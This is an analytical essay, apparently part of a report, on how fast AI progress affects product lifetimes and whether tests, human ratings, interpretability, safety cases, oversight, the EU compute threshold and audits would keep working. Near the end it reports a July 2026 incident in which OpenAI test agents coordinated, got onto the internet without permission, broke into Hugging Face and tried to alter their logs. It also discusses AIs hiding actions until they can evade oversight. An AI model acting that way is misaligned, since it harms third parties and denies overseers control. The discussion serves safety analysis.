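Even an essentially opaque system may be reliable enough to use. A weather forecast takes far more steps of calculation than anyone could follow in a lifetime, so by Humphreys' definition the calculation is essentially opaque to humans. Forecasts are still usually reliable enough for people to plan a weekend around.

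Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in relying on an opaque process if they have good evidence that it usually gives correct results. This evidence can come from testing the software against known answers, checking that the results hold up under different assumptions, looking at past successes and failures, and asking experts. Durán and Formanek were writing about simulations, in which scientists write the equations and know what each one represents. Experts have much less to examine in a trained neural network, so they have to rely more on testing and past performance.

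Past performance can support fairly precise conclusions. Suppose a system has handled 1,000 cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of such a run would be

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

so an observer can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is lower than that. But this holds only if the cases are independent of one another, the system stays the same and future cases resemble past ones. It is also no help with rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases, someone would need about three million cases without a failure.

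How much explanation people need therefore depends on the task. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on a Lean proof from a system nobody understands, as long as the formal statement is right. A hospital might reasonably use an unexplained program to read X-rays if doctors have confirmed its results in thousands of similar patients. The government has neither a check like Lean's for the pension reform nor a long series of similar cases, so it needs reasons that people can assess, or at least a way to reverse the decision. Legal duties of human oversight and safety methods that depend on interpreting a system also require more than a good record.

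A good track record takes time to build, which is a problem in any fast intelligence explosion. Suppose doctors need a year to find out whether a treatment worked, and developers replace the AI system that recommends treatments every three months. By the time doctors knew how well one version performed, three newer ones would have come out. The old results would still be some guide to the new system if each version was a modest improvement on the last, but they might be no guide after a change of kind.

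## When do deployed AI products and software become obsolete?

AI products already become obsolete within months, without any break. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT in October, and its successors were also language models. A switch to a different kind of AI would matter most for products that steady progress doesn't make obsolete for years, and for people who rely on a system because of its past record.

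### Three ways to become obsolete

A product is obsolete when it is no longer worth using or relying on. This can happen because it stops working, something else outcompetes it, or its users can no longer justify relying on it.

OpenAI plans to end programmers' access to GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. After that, a program that requests GPT-5 by name will get an error, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Some customers have fine-tuned GPT-5, or trained it further on their own examples, and their versions will stop working the same day, even though the model might have suited them for years.

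OpenAI made its general model good enough at programming to replace Codex, its separate programming model, and the last Codex model was version 5.3, from February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. That model could still write code as well as before, but customers had less reason to choose it.

A product can also become useless even though it still works and has no rival. The Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher from 1977, was safe only as long as nobody could try every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a key in under three days. The cipher still scrambled messages as designed, but nobody could rely on it to keep them secret.

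Something similar can happen when a supplier changes the model behind a name. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December 2026. A customer's program keeps running, but if the customer chose Gemini 2.5 Pro after months of testing, those tests did not cover the model that now handles its requests.

Some AI products disappear while people still want them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back because some paying users needed more time to switch and preferred its conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. This rarely happens to ordinary software, because an old copy on a customer's computer costs its maker almost nothing. But a large AI model usually runs on the supplier's chips. Anthropic retires old models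 to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to migrate and cuts researchers off from models they are studying. Customers can avoid the problem by running an open model on their own servers.

### Would something replace ChatGPT?

*The Singularity as a Systems Problem, Not a Problem of Scale* uses the break model to predict that ChatGPT as a whole will be replaced. But ChatGPT is a service that has run on a series of AI models, and the service and the models have had very different histories.

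OpenAI's GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, while the first ChatGPT model, in 2022, answered questions. From late 2024, OpenAI's models reasoned at length before answering, and by 2026 they could also carry out tasks. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026 for everyday use, can look through a customer's history, diagnose what probably went wrong with an order, and prepare or carry out a solution.

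The service has changed much less. People still type into a box and read the reply, and many of them pay a subscription. Programmers still send a request to a model by name. According to TecAdmin, most code can switch from GPT-5 to its successors by changing that name, though a few settings differ. But in August 2026 OpenAI replaced an entire method of programming access, the Assistants API. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI also closed Atlas that month, a web browser it had launched in October 2025, and pointed users to similar features in ChatGPT.

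So far, the service has developed while OpenAI has repeatedly replaced the models inside it. This is only weak evidence about a break, because all of those models were language models. Google Translate is a better test, because in 2016 Google switched it to a different kind of system. The old system chose translations from tables of phrases and their probabilities, and the new one was a neural network. People kept using the same web page, but the phrase tables became obsolete, along with much of what engineers knew about improving them.

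An assistant can also disappear while the software around it survives. Microsoft introduced Clippy, an animated helper for its office programs, in the 1990s and dropped it because users found it intrusive and often wrong, as Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* recounts. Word and Excel developed continuously, and Microsoft now offers Copilot in them, a language-model assistant that didn't develop from Clippy.

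The break model could therefore be right that existing AI models would become obsolete but wrong that the services built on them would. If OpenAI had a completely new kind of AI, it could offer it through ChatGPT's existing text box. ChatGPT would be in more danger if a rival built the new system first and didn't share it, or if people no longer needed to give AI systems instructions.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Ray Kurzweil's theory of progress, in which overall growth stays smooth because new technologies keep replacing old ones. Kurzweil expects each technology to grow exponentially for a while and then level off, and the next to build on it and grow faster. Smooth overall growth doesn't protect a company whose product depends on a technology that has levelled off.

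### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, which held the top position for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, so some of the changes are too small to mean much. For instance, GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher.

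A model can remain in use long after another surpasses it. The table shows how long three OpenAI models stayed available in ChatGPT and through the API, using dates from Epoch AI, OpenAI, TecAdmin, and Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*.

| Model | Released | Left ChatGPT | End of programming access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026, after 6 months | 11 December 2026, after 16 months |
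| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026, after 4 months | 1 April 2027, after over 16 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026, after just under 6 months | No date yet |

OpenAI gave programmers six months' notice of GPT-5's shutdown, but during that time its recommended replacement changed from GPT-6.1 Sol in mid-November to GPT-6.2 Sol by December. The two models were released seven weeks apart, according to endoflife.date. A customer who tested and installed the recommended replacement could be a version behind within days.

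### Prompts and supporting code

Better models also make some prompting work obsolete. Users once got better answers by telling a model to think step by step, but this is mostly unnecessary now that developers train models to reason before answering. By July 2026, OpenAI had published separate prompting guides for eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). Instructions carefully tuned for one model may need changes for the next, even if the next one is better.

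Some supporting code remains useful for a different reason than the one it was written for. GPT-5 accepted at most 272,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so developers wrote programs to split long documents. GPT-6.2 Sol accepts about a million tokens, but OpenAI doubles the input price for any request over 272,000. A 300,000-token document therefore no longer has to be split, but sending it in two halves at the normal price of $2 per million tokens reduces the input cost from $1.20 to $0.60.

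When a model improves, code that checks its work can become less useful on old tasks and more useful on new ones. In the earlier example, a program let a model retry each failed step once, which raised its success rate on a ten-step task from 11 to 66 percent. A better model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete the task 90 percent of the time without retries and 99.9 percent with them, so the program helps much less. But on a 100-step task, retries would raise the better model's success rate from 37 to 99 percent.

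### How long a lead lasts

A simple formula relates a product's lifetime to the pace of progress. Let m be its lead, in index points, over whatever would displace it, and let g be the number of points that the best available models gain each year. The lead lasts

T = m / g

Suppose a company adds case law, instructions and checks to a language model and sells the result to lawyers. The product does legal research as well as a model that lacks these additions but scores 10 points higher on the ECI. If the best models gain 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace, they catch up with the product without such additions after eight months. At 30 points a year, they catch up after four. If a developer suddenly releases a model 10 points better than any before it, the company loses its lead that day.

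If the company also improves its product by p points a year, the lead lasts m / (g − p) years. When p is 12, a 10-point lead lasts 40 months if g is 15, but less than seven months if g is 30, so doubling the pace of the best models cuts the lead's lifetime to a sixth. The company can avoid much of this loss by rebuilding its product on each new model, which makes p nearly equal to g. Its case law and checks might then remain valuable for years.

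For a product whose only advantage is access to the best American model, the lag between Chinese and American models gives a rough estimate of m / g. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. At 15 points a year, a seven-month lag is about nine points.

A possible break makes little difference to the expected lifetime of a product that steady progress will soon displace anyway. Suppose there is roughly a 10 percent chance each year of a break that would end any product's usefulness, whatever its lead. If h is the annual rate of such breaks, the average lifetime becomes

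(1 − e^(−hT)) / h

With h = 0.1, the average lifetime of the legal product falls only from 8 to 7.7 months. A product that would otherwise last ten years would last 6.3 years on average. The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, but the result explains why a software start-up might reasonably ignore the possibility of a break while a hospital planning a ten-year system shouldn't.

These formulas use a single index for all kinds of work, so a model could gain 10 points mainly by getting better at math and leave the legal product's lead almost intact. Also, not all customers leave as soon as a better product appears.

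### When it pays to wait

If tools are improving quickly enough, someone who starts a long project later may finish it sooner. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when this is true for scientists who buy a computer to run a large calculation. Suppose the work would take N months with today's tools, and the speed of new tools doubles every D months. Someone who waits s months and then starts with the tools available at that point finishes after

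s + N × 2^(−s/D)

months. The best wait is

s = c ln(N/c), where c = D / ln 2

and if N is smaller than c, it's best to start immediately. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that computers doubled in speed every 18 months, which makes c about 26 months. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months was therefore worth starting right away.

With tools that double in speed every 8 months, c is only 11.5 months. A project that would take 24 months with today's tools finishes soonest if it starts about 8.5 months from now. The tools are then about twice as fast, so the work takes 11.5 months and the project finishes about 20 months from now.

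| Time for tools to double in speed | Best wait before 24 months' work | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | None | 24 months |
| 8 months | 8.5 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 8.2 months | 14 months |
| 2 months | 6.1 months | 9 months |

This assumes that people keep the tools they start with. If they can upgrade as they work, waiting is a mistake. If speeds double every 8 months, a team that started immediately and always used the latest tools would finish the same work in about 13 months instead of 20. Teams that use AI through a programming interface can often upgrade like this, because switching models may take only a small code change. Waiting makes more sense for work that can't be transferred, such as fine-tuning a model that its supplier will soon retire.

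The calculation also depends on progress continuing as expected. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same argument about computers but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. If tools stopped improving on the day the team began its 8.5-month wait, the project would finish after 32.5 months instead of 24. While it waits, the team also goes without whatever the project would have produced.

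A break is a poor reason to wait, because nobody knows when it would come. The team can start now and start over with the new tools if they arrive. It would then finish as early as a team that had waited, and would lose only what it had spent on the abandoned work.

### Why older tools stay in use

Newer tools can cost more. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 mini to sort a million messages a month, with 500 tokens of input and 20 of output for each. At OpenAI's December 2026 prices, as reported by TecAdmin, this costs $165 a month, compared with $600 for GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement. If GPT-5 mini already sorts the messages correctly, a more capable model has no extra value to the company. A cheaper model gives it more reason to switch. GPT-6 Luna would cost $60 a month, but the company would have to test whether it was good enough.

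Customers may also prefer a model whose behaviour they know. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, users objected that its replacement was worse. According to Infobae, some found that the newer model cut too much when summarising text, and others trusted GPT-5.6 more for cybersecurity. These complaints are anecdotal, but a newer model can easily be better on average and worse for a particular user.

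Businesses often value a promise of support more than the latest version. *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, made GPT-5.3-Codex the default model in its business versions on 17 May 2026, with support until February 2027. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and had stopped developing separate Codex models.

Even a simple switch between models can involve many small changes. Before OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from its Codex programming tool for ChatGPT subscribers, it told them to update default settings, saved configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to older models for organisations whose work depends on them. Certification can take much longer. In the United States, a company that significantly changes approved medical software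 generally needs a new review, unless regulators accepted a plan for such changes in advance.

These costs determine how often it makes sense to upgrade. Suppose each switch costs c in testing and repairs, and each month of progress would add a to the monthly value of having the newest tool. Someone who upgrades rarely loses value by using old tools, while someone who upgrades often pays for many switches. The total loss is smallest if the time between upgrades is

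n = √(2c / a)

months. If a switch costs $60,000 and a is $1,000, the best interval is about 11 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, a is $2,000, and the interval falls to 7.7 months. But those 7.7 months contain as much progress as 15 months did at the old pace. So when progress speeds up, customers upgrade more often and still fall further behind the best available tools.

### Is AI a normal technology?

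In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if researchers improve it quickly. People have to turn new methods into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work to benefit from those products. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around it. On this view, most existing tools would stay in use for a long time after a sudden improvement in AI.

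Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people, including doctors, were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve them. Unlike electricity, AI might also speed up its own adoption by writing and testing the new software and training the staff.

The two sides are partly describing different things, upgrades to existing services and adoption in new kinds of work. Upgrades can be fast because a supplier can change the model for all of a service's users at once, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Adoption can still be slow. For example, a hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, however good the model is.

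The disagreement is mainly about c, the cost of switching in the upgrade formula. If progress doubles and AI also cuts that cost from $60,000 to $15,000, the best interval between upgrades falls from 11 months to less than four, and customers end up closer to the best available tools than before. If most of the cost comes from negotiations, clinical trials and legal approval, AI can reduce it much less. The normal-technology argument is therefore strongest for hospitals, courts and power stations, and weakest for work that one person can do on a computer and check alone.

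### What a new kind of system would still need

Fast progress and a change of kind would affect deployed products differently. The table is based on the assumption that a change of kind would produce a capable system whose reasoning people can't read.

| Product | After fast, steady progress | After a change of kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service | Continues with newer models | Could continue if its operator can get the new system |
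| Prompts | Need revision, and some become unnecessary | Useless if the new system doesn't take written instructions |
| Fine-tuned model | Stops when the supplier retires the original model | Stops too, though the training examples may still be useful |
| Code that checks each step | Less useful on short tasks, more useful on long ones | Useless if there are no separate steps to check |
| Records of customers and orders | Still necessary | Still necessary |
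| Payment systems | Still necessary | Still necessary |
| Access controls | Still necessary, but need strengthening | Still necessary, but may not be strong enough |

The software most likely to survive stores facts or agreements that intelligence can't replace. Examples include programs for customer records and order tracking, which are among the oldest business software, according to Communications of the ACM. No system, however intelligent, can work out from general principles whether a particular customer paid on 3 March, so a person or program has to record payments when they happen. Today's AI agents depend on such records. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, has to look up an order's history in a company's existing databases.

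When a customer pays a shop £20, the customer's bank has to subtract the money, the shop's bank has to add it, and both have to accept the result. A superintelligent system could do the arithmetic instantly, but it would still need the banks to agree. It would also have little reason to use a large language model for the arithmetic. A model with 100 billion parameters typically performs about 200 billion operations for each token it writes, while an ordinary processor can add two numbers in one operation.

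The particular programs that do these jobs today could still be replaced. A new AI system could rewrite a bank's old software, and the bank could run both versions on the same transactions to see whether the balances matched. The old program would become obsolete, but the account records would carry over. Menus, forms and dashboards are less likely to last, because they help people find and enter information. If AI systems did most of that work, companies would need these screens mainly for the people who checked it.

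Access controls would become more important if people didn't understand how a system reached its decisions. For example, a bank might let such a system recommend loans but not transfer money, and use ordinary software to enforce the limit. The limit works only if the system can't get around it. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software weaknesses suggests that fast, steady progress could make existing access controls untrustworthy even without a change in kind.

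## Would tests, safeguards and rules made for today's systems still work?

Most tests, safeguards and rules for AI depend on assumptions about the systems they cover, and which of those assumptions would fail depends on the kind of progress.

The table lists eleven tools, with the main assumption behind each and a judgment about how it would fare. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

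| Tool | Assumption | Acceleration | Jump | Change of kind | Singular growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with fixed questions | Some questions are still too hard | Wears out sooner | May wear out at once | Mostly survives | Fails |
| METR's time horizon | Work that takes people longer is harder for AI | Wears out sooner | May wear out at once | May fail | Fails |
| Behavioural testing | A system behaves in use much as it did in tests | Less time to test | May fail | May fail | Fails |
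| Training on human ratings | People can tell good answers from bad | Fails sooner | May fail | May fail | Fails |
| Interpretability tool for language models | New systems have the same internal parts | Needs refitting more often | Mostly survives | Fails | Fails |
| Safety case based on inability | The system can't do the dangerous thing | Expires sooner | May fail at once | Needs new evidence | Fails |
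| Computing-power threshold | Dangerous models take a lot of computation to train | Misses more models | Depends on the cause | May fail | Fails |
| Human oversight | A person can judge the output and step in | Less time to learn each system | May fail | May fail | Fails |
| Duty to explain decisions | Someone can state the real reasons | Survives | Mostly survives | May fail | May fail |
| Duty to disclose that a system is AI | The operator knows where it uses AI | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
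| Yearly audit | The system stays much the same for a year | Fails | Fails until the next audit | Fails until the next audit | Fails |

The entries in the last column are nearly all the same because any tool that people have to update would fail under singular growth. Near the vertical part of the curve, capability would rise by any given amount in less time than an update takes. The entries in the other columns vary more, and several are debatable.

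### Tests run out of hard questions

In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level math problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent (also reported in Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*), and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in between Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. Wrong answer keys may have lowered the first score, but not by enough to explain the rise.

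METR's tasks became too easy even faster. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated". Epoch AI's capability index climbed fairly steadily throughout, so none of this required a break in progress.

In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks. In its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

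METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which becomes impractical to measure as tasks get longer. If models can now do 40-hour tasks and the pace holds, they will reach tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) in about 20 months and two working years in about 24. A person timed on a two-year task starting today would finish at about the time models became able to do it. Researchers therefore have to estimate the human time for very long tasks, which makes the measure less certain.

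The new version also includes work that requires judgment, where models still have much room to improve. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tests should last longer than coding tests, but people have to grade them, which is slower and depends on the graders recognising good work.

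Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, and so overstate what models can do in messy real work. He says that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. If he is right, a test can run out of hard questions long before AI has taken over the work the test was meant to represent. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation says of its own saturated benchmark that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

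A new kind of system would do less damage to benchmarks than steady progress has. A math test grades the answer, so it works on any system that can take the question and return one. Time horizons are more vulnerable because they depend on tasks that take people longer also being harder for the machine. This has been roughly true of language models, which learned from human writing. A new kind of system might easily do engineering work that takes a person a month but fail at a ten-minute errand, in which case no single task length would describe what it can do.

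A large jump in capability would be hard to measure. If a model gets every question on a test right, its score can't show whether it is one year ahead of the old trend or ten. The measurement might also come late. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may take some time to test a new model, or may not test it at all.

### Passing a test and behaving well in use

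Developers test a model's behaviour by giving it thousands of requests and looking for dangerous or dishonest responses. The results are informative if the model will meet similar situations in use. But a developer who tests a model without internet access and then connects it to a company's email has tested a different setup from the one being used. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that average performance can stay the same while behaviour changes in rare cases with serious consequences.

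Fast progress leaves less time for these tests. After a jump, the model may have abilities that nobody thought to test for. After a change to a new kind of system, developers could still run the old tests, but they would know much less about which faults to look for. Years of experience have taught them that language models invent references and agree too readily with their users. The new system might do neither but have other faults that none of the tests cover.

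### What raters can't see

Training on human ratings depends on people being able to recognise a good answer. Sienicki and Sienicki give a condition under which imperfect ratings are still safe to optimise. Let S(π) be the score that raters give to a way of behaving, π, and let H(π) be its real value to people. Suppose that the two never differ by more than ε:

|S(π) − H(π)| ≤ ε for every π the system could choose

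If ratings are never off by more than ε, the behaviour with the highest rating is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, because raters can overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. For ratings out of 100 that are never off by more than 3, the loss is at most 6 points of real value.

Raters may be accurate on all the answers they have seen and badly wrong about answers that only a stronger system would find. Suppose that one in a thousand possible answers is bad but so persuasive that raters score it above every good one. A system that considers 10 answers and picks the one raters would like best has a 1 percent chance of picking a bad one. If the system becomes better at searching and considers 1,000 answers, the chance rises to 63 percent, even though the raters and their instructions haven't changed. If it considers 10,000, it is almost certain to pick a bad one.

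Ordinary progress can gradually make human ratings unreliable, even without a change of kind. Developers can delay this by giving raters tools, or by training on answers that software can check. A jump is worse because the tools may not be ready. A change of kind matters most if the system produces something people can't read, because raters could then judge only the results.

### Interpretability tools and safety cases

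Interpretability tools depend more on the kind of system than the other tools do. The Jacobian lens, for example, should work on a much larger language model once researchers have recalculated it, but not on a system with no vocabulary. Researchers could still suppress parts of a new kind of system and see how its behaviour changed, but they would have to work out again what each part does.

Even if new models don't differ in kind from today's, adapting tests, safeguards and rules to them takes time. If researchers need four months to understand a new model well and developers release a replacement every three, each model will be replaced before researchers understand it well.

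A safety case combines several types of evidence, so it may survive the loss of one. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to base its risk assessments on AI's effects in the real world, tests of the best models, extrapolation from earlier trends, and information from companies. A jump makes the extrapolation worthless, while a change of kind makes experience with earlier models much less relevant. New tests and company information could still be useful after either.

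A 2026 METR review shows how hard it is to make such a case well, even for a familiar kind of system. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing response as a "no". Anthropic had also failed to consider that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of the work.

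METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Steady progress also makes an argument like Anthropic's out of date, because a claim that a model can't automate research supports a safety case only until a later model can. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded in November from her colleagues' study of Anthropic that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A developer in that position needs a different argument, for example that the model could cause harm but won't, or that other safeguards would stop it. Both are harder to support than the claim that a model lacks an ability, which can rest on a failed test.

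### The first failure that nobody can undo

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that updating safety methods from one model to the next won't be enough. Developers can learn from failures only while their systems are too weak to overpower people. Eventually the methods have to work on a system that could overpower people, and if they fail then, nobody can try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

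This argument applies even if capability rises gradually. Some system will still be the first that could win a conflict with humanity, and the consequences of a failure change abruptly at that point.

In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of the argument. He accepted that the critical attempt has to succeed the first time, but denied that developers can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. If progress is gradual, the system just before the critical one will be almost as capable, so most of the critical system's problems should already have appeared in its predecessor.

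A simple model shows what this reply assumes about the size of the steps. Suppose that safety methods start to fail in some new and serious way about once every 20 points of capability, at random, and that developers repair each failure before they build the next system. Only failures that first appear in the critical system can then do irreversible harm. If that system is 5 points above the one before, the chance of at least one such failure is

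1 − e^(−5/20) ≈ 22%

If it is 40 points above, the chance is 86 percent.

Speed matters as well. Suppose a new system arrives every three months, 5 points better than the last, but a repair takes six months. When the critical system arrives, developers haven't yet repaired the failures they found in its predecessor. Any failures from the last 10 points of progress are therefore still open, and the chance of at least one rises from 22 to 39 percent. If developers knew which system was critical, they could bring the chance back to 22 percent by waiting another three months. Waiting would not shrink a 40-point jump, so a pause is a poor remedy for progress that comes in large steps.

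The model favors Christiano's position because it assumes that every failure appears as soon as a system is capable of it, and that people notice. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that waits until it can hide all its actions, a failure that people would not see in any weaker system. If the worst failures are mostly of that sort, small steps help much less. The two sides probably disagree mainly about whether they are, and no one can resolve that disagreement by looking at a capability curve.

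An incident in July 2026 provides a little evidence. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to security tests that were supposed to be separate. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. People could still investigate and respond, and Live Science reports that OpenAI later had to abandon its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. So some dangerous behaviour does show up early, as Christiano's reply requires. But the methods that OpenAI had tuned on earlier models didn't prevent it, and the incident doesn't rule out other failures that nobody has detected.

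### Smooth growth can also outrun safeguards

Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, deny that the problem depends on an abrupt jump. They define the gap between capability and control as

G = C_AI − C_control

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for people's ability to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens, however smoothly both of them grow.

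Suppose today's safeguards would be adequate for a system 30 points more capable than the best current one. If capability rises by 15 points a year and safeguards improve by the equivalent of 10, this 30-point margin lasts six years. If capability speeds up to 30 points a year and safeguards don't speed up, it lasts 18 months. If both double their pace, it lasts three years. A sudden jump of 30 points would use up the margin at once.

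The gap between capability and control widens in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula because of how they define the terms, and they don't present this as evidence that capability is in fact outpacing control. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two. A single total could also improve because of gains elsewhere while one route to harm remained unprotected. And a gap can grow for years without danger if the margin is large, while a constant gap may already be unsafe.

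The formula does show that people should try to find out whether AI speeds up work on safeguards as much as work on capability. Ord thinks an explosion may speed up capability more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues expect the answer to differ by field. In computer security, AI can help both attackers and defenders at digital speed. In biology, AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

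### The EU's computing-power threshold

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Steady gains in training efficiency weaken a rule that uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024. If efficiency triples each year, an equally capable model would take about 7 × 10^24 operations in 2025 and 2 × 10^24 in 2026. Both later models would fall below the threshold but could cause just as much harm. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the 2025 model would take only 2 × 10^24 operations.

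The threshold still covers the leading models as long as their developers keep using more computation. It would also cover a jump that came from an unusually large training run, but it might miss one that came from a better method or a new kind of system that needed much less training. The European Commission can partly remedy this by changing the threshold or designating a model on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. However, it would need to notice the model first, and benchmarks that no longer contain hard enough questions would help little.

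### What an uninterpretable system could still satisfy

Other parts of the Act set duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and deciding who gets credit, but these don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A person who oversees such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must give customers enough information to use the system properly. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

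None of these duties requires anyone to understand the system's internal computation, which even the developers of language models don't fully understand. A bank could assess loans with a completely opaque system, whether a language model or something entirely new, and still comply with many of them. It could tell applicants that it uses AI, keep a record of every application and result, publish the system's error rates for different groups, and let an employee overrule the system's decisions.

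Oversight is harder. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to step in, and a way to change the outcome. An opaque system can remove the evidence while leaving the reviewer the authority and the means to change the outcome. Suppose the bank's employee sees only "reject" and the applicant's file. She can reverse the decision, but unless she assesses the loan herself, she has no reason to reverse one rejection rather than another. If she reviews 200 decisions a day, her approval will be a formality. The bank has to either give her fewer decisions or set limits that don't depend on her judgment, such as a maximum loan that the system can approve alone.

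The right to an explanation is the hardest case, though it is already difficult to uphold without a break. A language model can write a clear reason for rejecting the applicant that may have nothing to do with how it reached the decision, just as Claude's description of how it added numbers didn't match how it added them. A system that couldn't give reasons would at least not mislead the applicant in this way.

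The bank could still run the same application again with the applicant's income raised by €3,000. If the system then approves the loan, the applicant learns something that would help her apply again. This works on any system that gives consistent answers, however it is built. But it may not meet the legal standard, because one changed result doesn't identify all the main reasons for the decision, and it is much less useful when the decision depends on hundreds of facts in combination.

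An uninterpretable system could satisfy rules about disclosure, records, measured performance and the power to stop it. Rules that require a person to judge an individual output or give the real reasons for it would be hard for it to meet. Which rules a system can meet depends on how it works and what it produces, so even an intelligence explosion might not change this if the systems remained language models.

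### Audits that come too late

A yearly audit relies on the system staying much the same until the next audit. If a developer replaces its model every three months, auditors see one version in four. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than the seven weeks between two of OpenAI's releases that autumn.

Rules could instead require a new audit whenever capability has risen by a set amount. With a threshold of 10 index points, audits would come every eight months if capability rose 15 points a year, and every four months if it rose 30. A jump of 10 points would trigger an audit immediately. A new kind of system might not trigger one, because its score could be exactly on trend, so the rule would also have to cover major changes in design. The threshold works only if the index can still measure the best models.

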